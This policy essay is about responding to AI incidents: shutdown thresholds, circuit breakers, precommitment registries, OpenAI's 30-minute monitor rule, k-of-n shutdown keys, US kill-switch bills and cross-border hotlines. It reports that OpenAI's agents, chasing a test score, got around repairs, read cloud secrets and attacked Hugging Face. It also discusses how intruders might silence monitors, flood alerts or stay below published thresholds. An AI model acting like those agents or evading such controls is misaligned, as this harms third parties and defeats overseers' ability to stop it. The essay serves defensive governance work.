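A forged order could do the same damage as a mistaken one. A message like the fake police requests that Lapsus$ sent could take a lab's models offline. Attackers could also target any remote shutdown switch. Slashdot describes a proposal for AI chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence, a mechanism its authors warned criminals might exploit. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, opposes requiring a kill switch mainly on the grounds that the switch itself would be dangerous.

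A forged order to keep going may be more dangerous than a forged order to pause, because it looks like normal practice. In the stolen-weights case, the intruder could have written to the lab in the agency's name and asked it to leave the transfer running for another day so that investigators could trace it, a request that real responders do make. A lab should therefore demand more proof that an order is genuine before continuing than before pausing.

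How sure responders need to be that an alarm is real depends on how the harm from stopping compares with the harm it would prevent. Suppose stopping does harm *c* whether or not the alarm is real, and prevents harm *M* if it is. Stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds *c/M*. If pausing a test does 1 unit of harm and a break-in would do 100, any chance above 1% is enough. If a shutdown does 800 units of harm and the incident would do 1,000, responders need to be more than 80% sure. A single threshold for every kind of shutdown would be badly wrong for at least one of these cases.

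### Circuit breakers and escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different rules for different incidents. It covers catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July intrusion was not such a catastrophe, since OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew what they were doing, but the paper's reasoning also applies to smaller incidents.

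Gruetzemacher separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. Accidents arise from the way systems interact, for example when many agents react to one another faster than people can follow. The remedy is a circuit breaker, a preset automatic stop that responders can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading in a crash this way, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against human control and will adapt to whatever responders do. For these incidents, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe measures. Each step needs approval from more senior people than the one before, and stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

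Three classes describe how much disruption an incident justifies:

| Class | Scale of the response | For an accident | For an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local, up to one facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, defensive AI |
| 1 | Restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Shutting networks, denying computing power, an international response |
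| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting cross-border links | Shutting off power and production |

A false alarm at Class 2 could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable there, and wants very strong verification and approval at the highest political level. The exception would be a breaker with an extreme threshold, in case people could no longer carry out the measures themselves. Gruetzemacher also raises the possibility of a protocol that defaults to shutdown if nobody can reach the people in charge. That seems dangerous in a compromised network, because an intruder could trigger a shutdown just by blocking contact with them.

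The framework does not cover detection or verification, so it offers little help in deciding whether an incident is an accident or the work of an adversary. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a test score, with no evident aim of escaping human control, which suggests an accident. But they also got around the July repairs, as an adversary would. At Class 0, responders can avoid the question by using the circuit breaker first, since it has few drawbacks, and then restarting with the precautions they would take against an adversary. OpenAI instead resumed its hacking tests on 7 July without having dealt with the agents' behaviour. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts responders back where they started.

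If an accident damages the breaker or an adversary tampers with it, the system should disconnect rather than keep running.

### Deciding in advance

A breaker needs a threshold, and in 2025 there was no agreement on one. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for RAND, found gaps at three stages:

- **Detection.** Developers and governments didn't agree on which warning signs mattered. They relied mostly on developers' own tests, and a model may behave differently when someone is testing it.
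- **Escalation.** No clear threshold existed for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.
- **Containment.** Firewalls and similar tools might not be enough, and containment could fail if an AI system had gained control of substantial resources before anyone noticed.

The July intrusion bore out the gap in escalation most clearly, because OpenAI's staff had no rule that obliged them to stop the test.

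In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes filling such gaps through precommitment, or settling the response before the crisis. Labs already state in their safety policies when they will hold back a model, but say much less about what each organisation will do if prevention fails. Under Mengesha's proposal, a public authority would keep a library of scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a dated "if-then" plan with the threshold for acting, the action, and the staff and money set aside for it. A company might post a bond and lose it if it failed to act when its threshold was met.

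Mengesha bases part of the argument on experiments in which players must jointly pay to avert a climate disaster. When players don't know where the danger point is, they stop contributing, even if they would all prefer to cooperate. Mengesha thinks AI companies face the same difficulty because each is unsure what the others would do.

Precommitment also helps when the chain of command is in doubt. With a written trigger for shutdown, an engineer at 3 am can stop a test without asking a manager who may be unreachable or compromised. Others can also tell if the lab failed to act, by comparing what it did with what it filed. And a rival that notices a problem would know whom to call. At present, finding the right person could take hours or days, according to *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, in which the campaign group ControlAI argues for such switches.

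Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist fixed triggers. These triggers reduce managers' freedom, and the company that stops bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit. Badly set triggers also do harm, because repeated false alarms create pressure to relax them. An intruder who read the registry would also know exactly which thresholds to stay below. Mengesha would let only the relevant organisations and the authority see the plans, but the intruder might be among them. A lab could file its contacts and planned actions openly and submit only a hash of its detection thresholds.

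### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a precommitment of its own after July. Its technical report describes monitors that examine models' written reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to terminate tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

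On 19 July responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the hacking tests. If the new rule had covered that day's alert, the pause would have been due within 30 minutes, more than two hours before agents read the secrets in OpenAI's cloud. But responders would have needed to know what to pause. OpenAI is developing a tool to halt every test of a given type, which would let them stop all the hacking tests while they worked out which one was responsible.

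Defaulting to a pause reduces the harm from delay because the agents no longer keep running while people are uncertain. It also makes it harder for a manager who wants a test to continue to control the outcome. If stopping requires a decision, that manager can keep the test running by asking for more evidence or not returning a call. If the default is a pause, stalling halts the test, so the manager has to make the case for continuing by a deadline and in front of colleagues who may remember it.

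A captured employee could still declare the alert false. OpenAI's description doesn't specify whether one team can do so alone, and requiring two would be safer. "False" should mean that nothing crossed a limit. If it means only that no outside intruder is involved, someone could repeat the mistake of 27 June. The rule also can't help if an intruder silences the monitor before the page goes out.

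An adversary could also abuse the rule by setting off alarms. Suppose a lab gets 10 severe alerts a week, fails to clear two of them in time, and pauses for four hours each time. It loses 8 of the week's 168 hours, or about 5%. If an intruder causes another 70 alerts that are just as hard to clear, the lab pauses 16 times and loses 64 hours, or 38%. After a week of that, managers would probably raise the threshold for pausing, which may be what the intruder wanted.

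Pausing only the affected activity and tracing repeated alerts to their source both limit this kind of abuse. The pause should freeze the agents without deleting anything, so that the evidence survives. It should also leave the monitors and any defensive AI running, because otherwise an intruder could set off an alarm to switch them off.

### Three keys out of five

One person could order a test paused for a few hours, because this causes little disruption. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies use is too disruptive for one person to order, so a lab could give cryptographic keys to *n* people and require at least *k* of them to approve. Engineers call this a *k*-of-*n* rule.

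Suppose there are five holders and up to two may be compromised or captured.

| Approvals needed | Can the two bad holders trigger a shutdown alone? | Can they block one by refusing? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No, because the three honest holders are enough |
| 4 | No | Yes, because there are only three honest holders |

If *f* of the *n* holders are bad, the number required to act, *k*, must be greater than *f*, so that the bad holders can't act alone, and no greater than *n* − *f*, so that the honest holders can act without them. If two of five holders are bad, only *k* = 3 works. Because the lock does the counting, the holders don't need the larger group that Byzantine agreement requires for unsigned messages.

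If each of the five holders independently has a 10% chance of being bad, the chance that three or more are bad is about 0.9%. The risk would be much higher if all five worked for the same lab and feared the same loss of revenue. A better set might be the lab's head of security, a member of its board's safety committee, an outside evaluator, a cloud provider and a government office.

The rule assumes that every honest holder answers. If two holders are bad and one honest holder is asleep, only two honest approvals remain and the shutdown fails. Adding a sixth key while still requiring three approvals solves this. Two bad holders can't act alone, and three honest holders can approve the shutdown even if a fourth is missing.

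Deception is a harder problem. Two bad holders can't shut down a model by themselves, but they can if they fool one honest colleague. If everyone relies on the same dashboard, an intruder who controls it might fool all of them. Holders should therefore check evidence from different places and call back to confirm each request.

The number of approvals required can also differ by action. Any one holder might be able to pause a model for four hours, while a longer shutdown or a restart would need three approvals. A single bad holder could then waste four hours, so the lab should not let the same person pause a model twice in a row without a second approval. A false Class 2 shutdown would be so destructive that it might be right to require four or five approvals, even though bad holders could then block the shutdown.

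### Who could order a shutdown by law

A lab's key holders might all refuse, so several US proposals would let the government overrule the company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models, cut off users and suspend accounts. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, order a company to do so. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave the decision to a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

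| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| What has to be shown | An incident has occurred: interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
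| When a court is involved | Afterwards, if the company asks within 60 days | Before the model stops |

Under the Kill Switch Act, the company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day. The order would have to be proportionate, and the bill lists milder steps for regulators to consider, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or going back to an earlier version. Rasser thinks the government lacked intermediate measures of this sort in June.

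This allows a fast response but relies heavily on one official. The Secretary has to consult two colleagues but doesn't need their agreement. A captured Secretary could shut down a company the president disliked, or ignore a real emergency. The trigger is also broad, because "loss of control" includes a model pursuing any goal its developer or operator didn't intend, which could describe many ordinary failures. The bill also has no procedure for a company to check that an order is genuine.

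Yet the bill might not have covered the July intrusion. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could reply that the agents had left the test when they attacked Hugging Face, but a lab's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still applied, and the dispute could delay an urgent shutdown. The published text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's notice, so the drafters can't have had that incident in mind. The bill's sponsors, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, announced it days after OpenAI's admission (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

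Anthropic's draft would in effect require both the Commerce Department and a judge to agree to a shutdown. A captured Commerce Department couldn't stop a model without persuading a judge, which is real protection against an order like the one in June. But either could block a shutdown, and the draft would bar every other agency from suspending a model. It would probably have been useless in July, because no one could have shown an imminent risk of 50 deaths. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making such orders hard to obtain, since it just lost two models to such an order, though that experience is also a fair reason to want a judge involved.

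A compromise would let an agency order a pause that expires after, say, 72 hours unless a court extends it. The agents would stay stopped while someone outside the agency's control promptly checked the evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for broader government powers than the company's draft contains. In a June essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wanted the government to be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Commerce Department's letter arrived days later. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), adds a power to block risky training, evaluators who work inside the labs, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails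 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed some of its own training. These measures suit decisions that take weeks and would do little in the first hour of an incident. The evaluators could be an exception, since they would make good key holders.

In October, Klaassen and Frazier still considered it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when (*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, 2026).

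### When another government may be responsible

The US government can order an American company to shut down a system, but it can't lawfully switch off a server in another country. Gruetzemacher expects that stopping a system spread across borders would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Coordination is difficult if one of those governments may have launched the attack.

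Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends that governments draft agreements before they are needed, as the United States did with an amendment on refrigerant gases years before other countries adopted it in 2016. It also recommends setting up private channels between decision-makers, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow created after the Cuban missile crisis. Chatham House thinks large international meetings are too slow for an emergency, though they can settle the shared vocabulary and "red lines" that a quick call depends on.

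The United States and China have some experience with such links. They agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008 and a hotline for cybercrime disputes in 2015. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no channel for AI incidents. A telephone link also works only if the other side answers. When the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

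Calling a government that may be behind the attack tells it that someone has noticed. But the caller can still learn something while revealing little. It could give the addresses of the servers involved, ask the government to stop the activity and preserve the logs, and set a time for an answer, without saying how it found out. An innocent government could act on that request, and a guilty one could stop the attack without admitting anything, which would still end the harm. The caller should check whether the activity has stopped before believing the answer.

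Asking a question is also much safer than making an accusation, because the accused country may not be responsible. Chatham House recommends that allies investigate together before naming a culprit, as Britain and the EU did when they attributed a cyber threat to Russia in December 2024. A joint investigation helps only if each ally has its own evidence.

Whoever receives a warning also has to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. For AI incidents, Chatham House suggests building on the network of national AI safety institutes, whose technical staff already run tests together. These staff could call one another directly while diplomats use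 the hotline, so that a warning held up in one ministry would still reach someone who could act on it.
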